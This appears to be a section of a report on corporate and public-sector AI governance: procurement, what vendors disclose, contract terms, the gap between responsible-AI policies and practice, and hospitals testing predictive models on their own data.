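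An approved tool may reduce unauthorized AI use more than a stricter ban, because it removes much of the reason to evade the rule. Outlook Business reports that some Tesla employees relied on personal AI accounts before the company launched an internal platform with models from several developers. The platform gave them an approved way to do the same work, although it is unclear how many stopped using their own accounts.

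Spending caps are intended to save money, but they could create a data risk by pushing employees back to personal accounts. After Accenture introduced its $29 allowance, some employees tried to upgrade to a premium plan that includes $250 of use a week, and one found the upgrade apparently blocked, according to internal messages seen by Cox. Another had lost access to Claude altogether. These employees were looking for a solution within the company's rules, but someone with a deadline and no project to charge might instead pay for a personal account and paste in the client's files.

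## What buyers find out before they sign

Vendors have the strongest reason to answer a firm's questions about what an AI tool does before the firm signs. A full purchase starts with a need, followed by a request for proposals, the vendors' answers, a security review and a contract, and the firm reconsiders it at renewal. The best evidence on what buyers learn during this process comes from American cities.

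### The need and the request for proposals

For *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI*, Johnson, Silva and colleagues (2025) interviewed 19 employees of seven cities between December 2023 and June 2024. Most worked in IT or innovation departments. Five of the cities could not develop AI themselves, and all seven bought it under the same rules they use to buy pencils and school buses.

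A city's purchase starts when a department decides what it needs, often after a vendor's sales staff have shown it what AI could do. For a large purchase, the city then publishes a request for proposals, which sets out its requirements and invites vendors to compete. In one city, ten employees score each proposal from 1 to 15 on criteria such as the project plan and the team's qualifications. They then meet to choose three vendors for a live demonstration.

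Scoring lets a city compare vendors fairly, but only on the criteria the city lists. For software, these are usually security, ease of use, ease of set-up and compatibility with existing systems. Judging software by these criteria assumes that it does what its programmers intended, which is a poor assumption for AI. A chatbot can meet all four and still give residents false information. One city bought a chatbot without discussing inaccurate answers with the vendor.

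Vendors often left out basic facts unless the city asked for them, and many employees did not know what to ask. One procurement specialist told the researchers, "I don't really know what the risks are to working with AI."

### Routes around review

Many purchases never reach a request for proposals.

| Route | Why it skips review | What the buyer may miss |
|---|---|---|
| Small purchase | The price is below a threshold, so an employee can pay by card | Competing proposals, negotiation and sometimes any IT review |
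| Free tool or trial | There is nothing to pay | The same, including any check on what the vendor does with the data |
| Donation | The city buys nothing | The same, unless the city reviews gifts |
| Another buyer's contract ("piggybacking") | The city adopts terms that another government negotiated | The chance to add its own terms on AI |
| AI feature in existing software | The city already has a contract | Any new review at all |

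Johnson and colleagues conclude that cities acquire most of their AI by such routes. They base "most" on what employees told them, not on a count of purchases, but the low price of many AI tools makes it plausible. One city, for example, ran a generative AI pilot for $5.

The risk of an AI tool depends far more on the data it receives and the decisions it affects than on its price. A procurement director said that purchasing thresholds are meant to "triage risk" by price. That works for school buses, where a bigger order can waste more money. But in one city, an employee used a free transcription tool whose vendor could have collected confidential information about residents.

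Some cities have started reviewing tools regardless of cost. One sends even donations through a central review. Three have set up a separate AI review, which staff request by filling in a form or opening a ticket. In one of these, the form is part of the purchasing system staff already use, which makes it harder to ignore than a separate form, so the reviewers are fairly confident of catching new tools.

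AI features in existing software are harder to control because the vendor can add them after the city already depends on the product. Several employees struggled to switch such features off. One city stopped paying for Zoom because it was uncomfortable with the AI notetaker, but it could hardly have dropped its main office software. The law firm Cleary Gottlieb warns in *Managing AI Risk* (2026) that such additions can also bypass private firms' reviews.

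### What vendors disclose

When buyers do ask about AI, vendors often leave out how well the product works. The GovAI Coalition, a group of more than 600 American public bodies, has a standard form for vendors called the AI FactSheet, with 23 open-ended questions about matters such as a system's purpose, training data and performance. In *Disclosure or Marketing?*, Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026) analysed the 39 completed FactSheets that vendors had submitted by October 2025 and interviewed nine people from vendors and ten from public agencies.

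Two researchers scored the answers on a three-point scale from the Center for Democracy & Technology, an American non-profit. A score of 1 meant little or no relevant information, and 3 meant substantive disclosure.

Vendors did best on intended use, where 16 of the 39 FactSheets scored 3. On training data, 22 scored 1 and 10 scored 2, so at most seven got full marks. One vendor wrote only that it had collected its data "with proprietary methods", and another that it had used "tens of thousands of images". On governance, many vendors left fields blank, gave broken links or said their processes were still in progress.

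Twenty-one FactSheets gave no performance results, and 18 of those mentioned a metric without giving a number. Some of the others gave a number, such as "90% response accuracy based on internal testing", without describing the test. No vendor reported results on a publicly available dataset, so buyers could not compare products.

An accuracy figure like 90% means little by itself. Suppose a city wants software to flag incomplete applications for building permits, and one application in ten is incomplete. Software that flags nothing would be right 90% of the time but would catch none of the incomplete applications. The city needs to know how many incomplete applications the software catches, how many complete ones it flags by mistake, and whether the test applications resembled its own.

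Other vendors answered the performance question with business results. One reported that staff spent 70 to 90 percent less time writing reports. A finance chief would want to know that, but the figure does not measure whether the reports are accurate.

A vendor with a low score may have good test results that it keeps private, so the score does not prove that its product is bad. The scores also depend on the researchers' judgement, since the scale was not designed for this form. But these vendors all chose to fill in a disclosure form, and vendors that refuse such forms may well disclose even less.

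### Why vendors say little

Vendors told Kuehnert and colleagues they feared that rivals would read their FactSheet answers, and one said it would leave out its methods because "that's our edge". American public records laws can require agencies to release what vendors send them, and the coalition publishes many FactSheets in a searchable registry.

The registry also serves as advertising for vendors. Small companies in particular saw the form as a chance to reach customers, and they had little to lose by giving vague answers. Vendors that want to join the coalition must first complete the form, but the coalition's reviewers mostly check the answers for completeness rather than accuracy.

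Vendors that build on another developer's model often do not know how that developer trained it. They could pass on the buyer's questions but may be unable to get answers. This helps explain the gaps in what they tell buyers about training data, but it is a weak excuse for the missing performance results, because a vendor can test its own product without knowing the model's training data.

Buyers share some of the blame. One public employee told the researchers that the agency did not care how the AI was programmed, only how it solved the problem. Others wanted technical results they could not interpret. A privacy specialist in Johnson and colleagues' study said her department asks vendors for R-squared, a measure of how closely a model's predictions fit the data, but has no way to tell whether the answer is good.

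Vendors have more reason to answer a buyer's questions if they could lose the sale by not answering. When one vendor called basic performance information "proprietary", a city IT director named Rebecca (a pseudonym) refused the purchase. Under city policy, the purchase needed her approval and that answer was unacceptable. In other cities, the people who ran AI reviews asked much the same questions but could not block a purchase, and many purchases went ahead even though the vendor had not met the city's standards.

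Kuehnert and colleagues recommend that agencies treat the FactSheet as the start of a conversation with the vendor. For example, one vendor wrote that it manages bias through "a mandatory human review process", and a buyer could ask who does the reviewing and how often they overrule the software. The advice is sensible, but vendors can be vague in conversation too, so someone still needs the power to stop the purchase.

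Buyers can also test a product themselves, as some hospitals do with the models they purchase. One city wanted to monitor its gunshot detection system, but the vendor provided neither results nor guidance, so staff developed their own metrics. Cities usually tested late, however, because they had to sign a contract before they could use systems that vendors kept behind a paywall. A buyer with enough leverage could ask for a trial on its own data first and make the purchase depend on the result.

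### Certificates as a substitute for evidence

Buyers who can't judge a vendor's answers about AI often rely on its security certificates instead. Kuehnert and colleagues found that agencies use SOC 2 reports and ISO standards as a sign of sound basic practice. In a SOC 2 report, an independent accountant examines a company's controls over matters such as security and confidentiality. ISO 27001 is an international standard for managing information security. Underhill (2026) writes in *SOC 2 Compliance Is Reshaping Enterprise Procurement* that large private buyers also increasingly rely on SOC 2 audits.

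Security audit reports, such as SOC 2 reports, are easy for a non-technical buyer to use, because the vendor either has one or doesn't. But an auditor who checks who can log in to a vendor's servers does not check whether its software drafts accurate refusal letters. A bank could choose a vendor with a flawless SOC 2 report and still send thousands of inaccurate letters.

A security audit may not cover the features that staff use. A May 2025 version of OpenAI's standard business agreement lets customers request the company's latest audit reports once a year. In the same agreement, OpenAI warns that its beta services have not gone through the same security measures and auditing as its other services, and it accepts no liability for them. An executive who has seen the audit report may not know that staff are using a beta feature.

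Buyers also have to trust the audit. In March 2026, IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* reported that an anonymous whistleblower had accused Delve, a startup that automates compliance work, of fabricating SOC 2 and ISO 27001 evidence. The accusers say that 493 of the 494 SOC 2 reports they examined were nearly identical, according to Corporate Compliance Insights. Delve disputes the allegations and attributes the similarities to standard industry templates, according to Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal*. Templates could explain a lot of shared wording, so the similarity alone doesn't prove fraud. But a buyer who asks only whether a report exists wouldn't learn whether the evidence in it was fabricated.

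In October 2026, the American accountants' association AICPA and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company launched a certification for AI systems and agents. They call it the first comprehensive, independent review of the business risk from such systems (Bramwell, 2026, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*). Buyers could learn more from it than from a security audit if the reviewers test how the products behave, but no general certificate can show how well a tool handles a particular bank's applicants.

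### What the contract promises

The contract determines how much of the loss the vendor covers if the product fails. Small buyers usually have to accept standard terms. In an article for the IAPP, two lawyers at Goodwin explain that developers offer enterprise terms to larger customers and negotiate only with the largest, who typically pay more for better protection.

Buyers and vendors disagree about who should pay for AI errors, and Morgan Lewis' *AI Deliverables and Liability* (2026) sets out both sides. If a vendor's AI tool writes code with a security flaw, the buyer will argue that the vendor should be as liable as if a human programmer had made the mistake. The vendor may reply that AI output is unpredictable, that the buyer may have supplied bad data or skipped a required human review, and that its fee is too small to justify unlimited liability.

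Vendors seem to be winning this argument. Mack's *Navigating AI Vendor Contracts and the Future of Law*, an article for Stanford's CodeX centre, compares AI contracts with ordinary contracts for online software. It uses data from TermScout, a company that rates and certifies contracts.

| What the contract does | AI contracts | Ordinary software contracts |
|---|---|---|
| Caps the vendor's liability | 88% | 81% |
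| Caps the customer's liability | 38% | 44% |
| Lets the vendor use customer data beyond what the service needs | 92% | 63% |
| Commits the vendor to comply with all applicable laws | 17% | 36% |
| Promises that the product matches its documentation | 17% | 42% |
| Protects the customer against other parties' intellectual property claims | 33% | Not given |

Mack describes the AI contracts only as "a sampling" from various vendors, without saying how many or how they were chosen. All six AI percentages could come from as few as 24 contracts, or from many more. If there were only 24, the gap in liability caps (88% against 81%) could easily be due to chance, but the gap in data rights (92% against 63%) probably would not be.

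The 92% figure for data rights could also depend partly on how TermScout scored contracts that do not mention AI training. In *Evaluating AI Contract Terms When Standards Don't Exist*, TermScout explains that many contracts are like this, and that it is unclear whether their silence favours the vendor or the customer.

Some large developers offer better terms than a buyer might expect from these figures. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* prohibit the company from training models on customers' content, and OpenAI's agreement does the same unless the customer explicitly agrees. Anthropic promises to comply with the laws that apply to providing its services, and OpenAI promises that its services will match their documentation. A smaller vendor that uses one of these developers' models may not make the same promises to its own customers.

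Some lawyers have attached a mistaken claim to the 88% figure. *AI Vendor Liability Squeeze* (Loring and Sevener, 2025) attributes the figure to "a recent study" and adds that the caps often limit damages to monthly subscription fees. Mack says that vendors often cap their liability at fixed amounts below industry norms, but does not mention monthly fees. Loring and Sevener later say in their post that caps are often set at annual fees or a modest multiple of them.

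A liability cap of 12 months' fees appears to be more typical than a cap of one month's fees. Both Anthropic and OpenAI use a 12-month cap, and Honigman's *AI Insurance Gap* reports that most AI vendor agreements do too. A firm that pays $100,000 a year could recover at most $100,000 under a 12-month cap, compared with about $8,300 under a one-month cap.

If faulty refusal letters cost that firm $2m, even the higher cap would limit the vendor's payment to 5% of the loss. The vendor might pay less, because both developers' terms generally exclude indirect losses such as lost profits. Both remove the cap when they defend a customer against an intellectual property claim, but that exception wouldn't cover the letters. Both also make the customer responsible for judging whether the output suits its purpose, so a buyer that received no performance results before signing has to produce its own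 afterwards.

Morgan Lewis' *Negotiating AI Provisions in Commercial and Technology Contracts* describes large buyers pushing for performance warranties, audit rights and liability tied to results, some of which vendors resist. An audit right is of little use to a firm with nobody to carry out the audit. A performance warranty is probably the most useful of the three to a non-technical executive, because to write one the two sides have to agree on what the product should achieve and how to measure it.

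### Renewal

By the time a contract comes up for renewal, the buyer has its own evidence of how the product works, but the cities in Johnson and colleagues' study often did not renegotiate. Several employees regretted the terms they had agreed to only after the systems had caused harm. One city that was struggling to reach its vendor discovered that its contract allowed only five support calls.

Under OpenAI's agreement, a customer that wants to leave or reduce its order must give at least 30 days' notice before renewal. If the contract renews automatically on January 1, a firm that waits until mid-December to review it has missed the deadline and is committed to another term. A firm that cuts its number of licences may also lose discounts on the rest.

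The product may also have changed by then. OpenAI can update its services during the contract. If an update materially reduces what they can do, the customer has five business days after receiving notice to decide whether to terminate. A new model that can do all the same tasks but makes different mistakes might not count as a material reduction. Anthropic's customers can leave at any time, but Anthropic can change its terms on 30 days' notice.

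A firm can protect itself by keeping a fixed set of test cases, such as 200 old loan files with known correct answers, and testing the model on them before signing, after each major update and before the notice deadline. Its executives can then compare the error rates without having to understand the model.

### From cities to private firms

Private firms can offer vendors secrecy, which cities often can't. A vendor can answer a bank's questions under a confidentiality agreement without worrying that a rival will obtain the answers through a public records request. The FactSheets may therefore make vendors look more secretive than they are with private customers.

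A confidentiality agreement does not help a vendor find out how another company trained its model, and it gives the vendor no reason to reveal poor test results. According to the law firm Cleary Gottlieb, many businesses rely on ordinary vendor checks when they buy AI, and often have limited audit rights and little access to training data or system logs. The firm advises companies on these problems and so has an interest in stressing them, but its account closely matches what city employees described.

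Private firms also remain responsible for the AI they buy, whatever assurances the vendor gives. Cleary Gottlieb cites a case in which the US Federal Trade Commission alleged that the pharmacy chain Rite Aid had failed to properly test and monitor an AI system from an outside supplier.

A large bank has more bargaining power than most cities, while a small business has less and will usually accept the vendor's standard terms. Private firms generally don't have to invite competing proposals, so a chief executive who likes a demonstration can skip that step. If a vendor leaves a question blank on a firm's form, outsiders will probably never know, whereas a journalist or researcher can ask to see a city's form.

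Researchers could find out how much secrecy matters by comparing what the same vendor tells public and private buyers. If the confidential answers contained test results missing from the public ones, private firms could learn a good deal by asking. If the confidential answers also lacked test results, the vendor has probably either not tested its product or withheld results it did not like.

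## Why many AI policies change little

Vendors often disclose little about how well their AI products work, so a buyer depends on its own rules to prevent harm. Many firms publish such rules under the heading of "responsible AI", a loose term for efforts to make AI fair, safe, private and accountable. A rule can fail because staff ignore it, or because it doesn't work even when they follow it, which is harder to notice.

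### Two kinds of decoupling

In *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977), the sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued that organisations set up departments, plans and procedures partly because outsiders expect a proper organisation to have them. Following every procedure would get in the way of the work, so managers keep the procedures on paper and let staff carry on much as before. Meyer and Rowan called this decoupling. They noted that such organisations tend to avoid close inspection, which would expose the gap between the procedures and the work.

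*From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk* (Bromley and Powell, 2012) reconsidered the idea as organisations faced growing pressure to bring their policies and practices into line. It distinguished the gap that Meyer and Rowan had described, which it called "policy-practice decoupling", from "means-end decoupling", in which an organisation carries out a policy that doesn't achieve its purpose.

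A European telecommunications company is an example of policy-practice decoupling in AI. *Striving for Responsible AI* (Thuis and Levina, 2025) reports a three-year study of the company. It had created a governance officer role and an ethical council, and it treated a shared platform for developing AI as a key part of its controls. But staff often used the platform in ways the company hadn't intended.

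As an example of means-end decoupling, suppose a bank requires loan officers to read every refusal letter that its AI tool drafts. The officers read all 1,000 letters a month, but they see only the letter, not the applicant's file. Fifty letters give a wrong reason for the refusal. The officers catch two that contradict themselves and approve the other 48, which are well written. An inspector would find perfect compliance, although the policy has only cut the error rate from 5% to 4.8%. To catch more errors, the bank would need to show officers the files, since they already read every letter and disciplining those who skip letters would not help.

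Outsiders can find it hard to tell how an AI policy failed. In October 2023, New York City published an AI action plan with principles such as fairness and accountability, and created a post to oversee them. By early 2024, a city chatbot was giving small businesses misleading advice about labour law, as Işık and Goswami (2026) report in *The Three Obstacles Slowing Responsible AI*. The city may never have tested the chatbot's answers, or its tests may have missed the errors.

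Horneber's review of earlier research, *Understanding the Implementation of Responsible Artificial Intelligence in Organizations* (2025), found that both kinds of decoupling help explain why organisations struggle to put responsible AI into practice. AI practitioners strongly influence the outcome. Some act as "institutional entrepreneurs", who push their organisation to change, and others as "custodians", who protect the way it already works.

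Researchers know much more about whether companies follow their AI policies than about whether those policies work. An interview can reveal that a team skipped a bias review, but finding out whether the review reduces bias requires comparing results with and without it. Of the 161 studies covered by *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry*, 106 used interviews and only two ran controlled experiments. Research on corporate social responsibility has a similar imbalance, and *How Companies Restrain Means–Ends Decoupling* (2024) calls for more work on what companies' activities achieve.

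### Why policies go unenforced

Investors increasingly expect companies to explain how they manage AI. The share of S&P 500 companies that disclosed at least one material AI risk rose from 12% in 2023 to 72% in 2025, according to figures cited by Fowler (2026) in *New data reveals AI governance gap between policy and practice*. Shareholder proposals about AI averaged about 30% support in the 2024 and 2025 voting seasons (Altiorem, *Responsible AI in practice*). A company can respond by publishing a policy within weeks, without changing how anyone works. Işık and Goswami interviewed more than 20 AI leaders, ethics officers and senior executives, and one adviser told them that companies base their principles on what they already do.

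Principles written for outsiders are often too vague for staff to apply. In *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers*, Smith, Luka and colleagues (2026) surveyed 303 people who work in product management, the job of deciding what a product team builds and getting it to customers. When asked about obstacles to using generative AI responsibly, 77% said it was unclear what "responsibility" looked like. Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO's *Responsible AI in practice* (2026) contrasts a general promise to protect employees from AI bias with a rule requiring a yearly bias audit of any screening algorithm. An employee can find out whether the audit took place, but has no obvious way to check whether the promise was kept.

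Even a clear rule takes money and time to carry out. In the product management survey, 46% of respondents lacked resources or tools and 39% lacked training. A data scientist at a financial institution told Işık and Goswami about a free software toolkit for checking fairness. The team didn't use it because nobody had connected it to their normal work or explained when to use it.

Firms may also reward staff for ignoring the policy. One product manager told Smith and colleagues that promotions depended heavily on shipping products. A manager who delays a release to test for bias bears the consequences of the delay immediately, while the benefit goes to customers who may never learn of it. Others assumed that another team had already checked. That assumption is reasonable for any one person in a large firm, but it is dangerous if everyone makes it, because the product may then be released untested.

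Finally, outsiders usually can't tell a working policy from an empty one. Suppose a policy page costs a firm $20,000 and a working programme of tests and audits costs $500,000. If investors and customers trust both equally, the firm saves $480,000 by publishing only the page. If being exposed for having an empty policy would cost it $2m, the page alone is still cheaper unless the chance of exposure is above 24% ($480,000 ÷ $2m).

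*Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (2026) models this kind of signalling among AI vendors, the firms that deploy their products, and regulators. It cites a study of leading AI developers' voluntary commitments to the White House. The study found that partial compliance was widespread and that companies reported their progress through marketing. Because it covered developers, it is only indirect evidence about the firms that buy from them.

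Firms can carry out an AI policy without achieving its purpose, a problem called means-ends decoupling, partly because they tend to measure what they can easily count. A company can far more easily report how many employees finished an AI course than whether they make fewer mistakes afterwards. Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO found that 31% of companies reported AI training, but only about 8% gave any figures for participation or effect.

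These causes don't require anyone to be dishonest. *Faking it or muddling through?* (Crilly, Zollo and Hansen, 2012) used 359 interviews inside and outside 17 multinationals and found that firms under identical pressures decouple policy from practice in different ways and for different reasons. Some gaps are deliberate, while others emerge because local managers respond without coordinating. Profit doesn't fully explain the gaps either, since responsible practice also varies among people strongly committed to a social purpose (*Beyond the principle-practice gap*, 2026).

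### How large the gap is

The AI Company Data Initiative, a project of the Thomson Reuters Foundation with UNESCO, has the largest set of public disclosures on the subject, covering 2,972 companies worldwide. It used a language model to search their annual reports, policies and websites, and recorded a practice only if the text stated it explicitly. Analysts checked at least 10% of the sample, and companies could correct or add to their entries.

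ISS also used public disclosures, from 3,048 US companies. Grant Thornton, an accounting and advisory firm, instead surveyed 950 senior business leaders in February and March 2026. Its report, *A widening ‘AI proof gap’ is emerging* (2026), describes what they said about their boards.

| Source | Measure | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO | Company reports board or committee oversight of AI | 40% |
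| Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO | Company reports a policy to ensure that a human oversees AI systems | 12.4% |
| Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO | Company reports a formal register of its AI models | 2.7% |
| ISS | Company discloses board oversight of AI | 8% |
| ISS | Company discloses policies on AI | 9% |
| Grant Thornton | Board has approved major AI investments | 75% |
| Grant Thornton | Board has set clear expectations for AI governance | 52% |

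Part of the fall from 40% to 2.7% in the AI Company Data Initiative reflects what companies choose to publish rather than policy-practice decoupling. Investors ask about board oversight, so companies mention it. Few outsiders ask for a register of models, and a firm may see no reason to reveal that it has one. In Morgan Stanley's survey, 41% of respondents said their company had a complete inventory of its AI models, compared with the 2.7% of companies that disclose a register. Similarly, 48% of the firms in Korst and Puntoni's survey reported a policy on human oversight.

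Neither method gives the true figure, because disclosures leave out private controls and survey answers can make a firm look better than it is. A company can have a detailed policy on its internal network and never mention it to shareholders, so ISS goes too far when it infers from the 9% that most large listed American companies use AI in a "policy vacuum".

The AI Company Data Initiative found 836 companies that reported an impact assessment, a study of how an AI system might affect people, their data or the environment. Only 28.7% of them also reported a policy on human oversight. These companies were willing to describe some of their work on AI, so reticence is a weaker explanation for the missing policies than it would be among companies that disclose nothing. They may still treat oversight as an internal matter.

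Much of the difference between the 40% and 8% figures for oversight comes from the samples. The AI Company Data Initiative favoured companies with a high market value and many employees, whereas ISS included many smaller ones. In the initiative's data, 16.4% of companies worth at least $50 billion reported independent resources for AI ethics, compared with 6% of those worth less than $2 billion. The initiative also counted oversight by a "committee", which may be a looser standard than oversight by the board.

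In Grant Thornton's *The AI proof gap* (2026), the share of boards that have set governance expectations is higher still, at 52%, although the publication also states that fewer than half have done so. The share is higher partly because an expectation is easy to set. A chair who asks management to be careful with customer data has arguably set one. The respondents also weren't necessarily on the board; 390 worked in operations, 313 in finance and 234 in IT, and only 13 were chief executives or managing partners.

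Despite these problems, the survey shows a gap that differences in disclosure can't explain. While 75% of boards had approved major AI investments, only 52% had set expectations for governance, so at least 23% had approved investments without setting expectations. Nearly three-quarters of organisations were piloting, scaling or running AI agents, but only one in five had tested a plan for responding to AI failures.

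Boards also seem to oversee AI piecemeal. Grant Thornton's *Make your board a springboard for AI benefits* (2026) counts a board as strong if it has attended briefings on AI, set expectations for governance and made AI risk part of its regular oversight. While 52% had set expectations and 54% had included AI risk in their oversight, just 11% had done all three. Boards following a serious programme would tend to take these steps together. If 40% or more had attended a briefing, 11% is no more than we would expect if the three steps were unrelated.

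Executives in different roles can also give different answers. In the same survey, 39% of chief information and technology officers thought their workforce was fully ready to adopt AI, compared with 7% of chief operating officers. A board that hears only from the technology chief may therefore believe the firm's training policy has worked, while the chief operating officer sees little sign of it.

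The best disclosure figures on the gap inside firms cover whether staff ever see the policy. In an earlier set of 1,000 companies from the AI Company Data Initiative, 76% of those with an AI strategy reported management oversight, but only 41% made their AI policy accessible to employees or required them to acknowledge it, according to Fowler. Some firms surely share the policy without disclosing that they do, but where firms don't share it, employees can't knowingly follow it.

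### What predicts implementation

Public pressure appears to produce policies more reliably than action. In *Doing versus saying*, Bughin (2025) examined how large global firms design and implement responsible AI. Social pressure was linked to design, or "saying", rather than implementation, while competitive pressure showed the opposite pattern. Only a small minority of companies had extensively built responsible AI into their operations.

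The result for competition is surprising because competition also makes firms hurry. Firms in competitive markets may use AI in more of their work and so have a greater need for controls that work. In an earlier article, *Translating AI Principles Into Industry Practice* (2023), Bughin reported that, among 1,500 of the world's largest listed companies, those with more uses for AI and higher spending on it had put more trustworthy-AI practices in place. Customers might also compare rival firms' controls, if they could see them.

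Bughin also found that a firm's AI capabilities, meaning its data quality, technical systems and talent, were strongly associated with responsible AI from design to large-scale use. For example, a bank with scattered records may be unable to test a lending tool for bias, a task that can take a bank with clean records and skilled analysts a few days. This suggests that non-technical executives may do more for responsible AI by spending on data and staff than by adopting another set of principles. But these are associations, and a well-run firm may simply be good at both AI and controls.

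Respondents to the product management survey reported what was present at their workplace and which practices they had adopted themselves. The practices that took the least effort were the most common. About 47% had taken steps to protect data privacy, which one person can often do alone. Only 25% had audited a generative AI tool, and 14% had carried out adversarial testing (deliberately trying to make a system fail). About 20% had done nothing.

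Smith and colleagues compared these practices across workplaces, accounting for firm size and industry. Leadership commitment, principles and policies were each associated with greater use of all eight practices. Clear incentives were associated with greater use of six, but had no significant association with privacy protection or transparency. This fits the idea that individuals can take small steps without a reward but need the firm's backing for ones that require more resources.

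The largest association was between adversarial testing and having a policy on generative AI, with an odds ratio of 14.44. Smith and colleagues say this makes the practice about 14 times more likely, which overstates it. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. If 5% of people at firms without a policy did such testing, their odds would be 5 ÷ 95, or about 0.053. Multiplying by 14.44 gives odds of 0.76 at firms with a policy, or a 43% chance. Testing would then be roughly nine times as likely at those firms, which is still a large difference.

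Policies were least strongly associated with audits, with an odds ratio of 2.20. If 20% of respondents at firms without a policy had audited a tool, about 35% would have done so at firms with one. So even at firms with a policy, most respondents may never have audited a tool, although a colleague in another department might have.

The study can't show that policies cause any of these practices. A firm that cares about safety might both write a policy and pay for testing, in which case the figures would overstate the policy's own effect. The same people reported both the conditions and their own conduct, so someone who thinks well of their employer may have exaggerated both. Only about half of the respondents called themselves product managers, and Google funded the research.

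Smith and colleagues also interviewed 25 product managers, mostly in the technology industry. Earlier studies had found that engineers and ethics staff saw product managers as gatekeepers who could stop a harmful product. The managers tended to think they were upholding standards set by their superiors. If those superiors are non-technical executives who assume the technical staff have dealt with the problem, nobody decides whether to stop a harmful product.

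### Can an empty policy gain force?

A policy that nobody enforces may still be worth having if staff can cite it later. Suppose a bank's policy states that AI must treat applicants fairly, but sets no test for fairness and names no one to run it. An analyst who wants to delay a lending tool for a bias check can cite the policy rather than just a personal opinion, and a manager who refuses has to explain why the check is unnecessary.

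*Minimum Viable Ethics* (2024) argues that companies often leave staff to interpret loosely enforced policies. This gives staff some freedom to act on values the company adopted only symbolically, which can narrow the gap between policy and practice.

The interviews by Smith and colleagues lend this some support. One product manager said that when leaders set expectations, others feel free "to say the thing they're worried about". Another said that principles from the top become a mandate for the people building the product. Some firms later turned informal habits into required procedures. At one, staff now record each dataset and its licence terms in a shared tool and get an approval number, which compliance staff can check.

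The industry also shows signs of progress. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* finds that awareness has grown, responsible AI work has become more professional and routine, and companies increasingly use toolkits and guidelines. But many practitioners still lack training and support from their organisation. The review compares different studies over time, so it can't show that a particular firm's empty policy later began to change what the firm does. Firms that began with serious policies could account for much of the progress.

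Time alone may not close the gap. Thuis and Levina found frequent misalignment at the telecommunications company despite its new roles, council and platform. But this is only one company, and the gap might have been wider without those measures. Researchers could test the early-stage argument by following many firms from the day they adopt a policy and recording when each first funds it, audits a tool or stops a project because of it. Comparing them with similar firms that had no policy would show whether the policy made those steps more likely.

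An AI policy that relies on staff to object puts the burden on people with little power. Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023), in *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, interviewed 25 people who worked on AI ethics in technology companies. They found that those who raised ethical concerns took on great personal risk, especially if they came from marginalised backgrounds, and that frequent reorganisations broke up the relationships they needed to get anything done. Employees who have seen a colleague suffer for objecting may decide not to cite the policy themselves.

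Employees who object to a use of AI may have nowhere to complain. Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO found evidence of an internal procedure for employees' AI complaints at only 2.3% of companies. Staff at other companies can often use a general whistleblowing line, but whoever handles the report may not recognise an AI problem or know who has the authority to fix it.

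## Which decision processes produce enforced safeguards

An AI policy depends less on brave employees if the firm builds checks into how it chooses and runs its tools. The best evidence on such checks comes from American hospitals, because a yearly national survey covers what AI they use and how they test it. Hospitals also resemble other firms that buy most of their AI. Many use predictive AI, which estimates, for example, a patient's risk of infection or chance of missing an appointment. In 2024, 80% of the hospitals using it got at least some of it from their electronic health records supplier (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025, *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024*).

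### A register of AI uses

A register lists each of an organisation's AI tools with its purpose, data and owner. BCG puts this inventory first among its six elements of a mature programme, which makes sense because nobody can test a tool they don't know about. But a register doesn't stop anything by itself, and an incomplete one can lead executives to think the firm has checked everything.

New York City's government has struggled to complete an inventory of its AI tools. In 2023, State Comptroller Thomas DiNapoli criticised the city's "incomplete and ad hoc approaches" to governing AI. His office checked again in 2026 and found that the city still had no complete inventory, according to Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026). The city relies on its agencies to report their own tools, and some risk assessments are voluntary. A city spokesperson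 pointed out that the annual report in March documented a record number of tools. Agencies may be reporting more of their tools or just using more, and the total doesn't show how many tools they left out.

Staff have little reason to report a tool if the report leads to a review. A firm can find unreported tools by comparing its register with records that the tools' users don't control, such as payments. Suppose the register lists 60 tools, payment records show 75, and 50 appear on both lists. The firm then knows of 85 tools. The register contains 50 of the 75 tools in the payment records, or two-thirds. If it also contains two-thirds of all the firm's tools, there are about 90 in total, so about five are on neither list. The true number is probably higher, because a free tool that one team tries out is likely to be missing from both.

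### Local evaluation

Local evaluation means testing a tool on the buyer's own data. A model can work well for one group of patients and badly for another, so a vendor's results may not apply to a particular hospital. Epic, the leading supplier of electronic health records, offered a model to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. *Moving beyond the benchmarks* notes that the model scored only 0.63 when outsiders validated it, far below its advertised performance. This score means that, given a patient with sepsis and one without, the model rates the first as higher risk 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

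Testing can also lead to a repair. *Evaluating Algorithmic Bias in 30-Day Hospital Readmission Models* examined models that predict which patients will soon return to hospital. One performed poorly in both Maryland and Florida when used as supplied. Retraining it on local data improved its predictions and reduced bias between groups of patients. Many buyers would need the vendor's help to retrain a model.

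Paige Nong of the University of Minnesota and colleagues analysed the 2023 survey, which covered 2,425 hospitals. Among those using predictive models, 61% had tested them for accuracy on their own data and 44% had tested them for bias, according to McDill (2025), in *New study analyzes hospitals' use of AI-assisted predictive tools*. Chang and colleagues report 82% and 74% for 2024, but the two pairs of figures count different things, so the gap between them doesn't measure improvement over the year.

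In both years, hospitals answered the same question about what share of their models had been evaluated on local data. They could choose all, most, some, few, none or "don't know". The 82% and 74% include hospitals that had tested only a few of their models. Nong and colleagues' figures are close to the share that had tested most or all of them.

| Share of hospitals using predictive AI | 2023 | 2024 |
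|---|---|---|
| Tested at least a few models for accuracy | 80% | 82% |
| Tested most or all models for accuracy | 63% | 71% |
| Tested at least a few models for bias | 73% | 74% |
| Tested most or all models for bias | 44% | 57% |
| Monitored at least a few models after launch | Not asked | 79% |
| Monitored most or all models after launch | Not asked | 58% |

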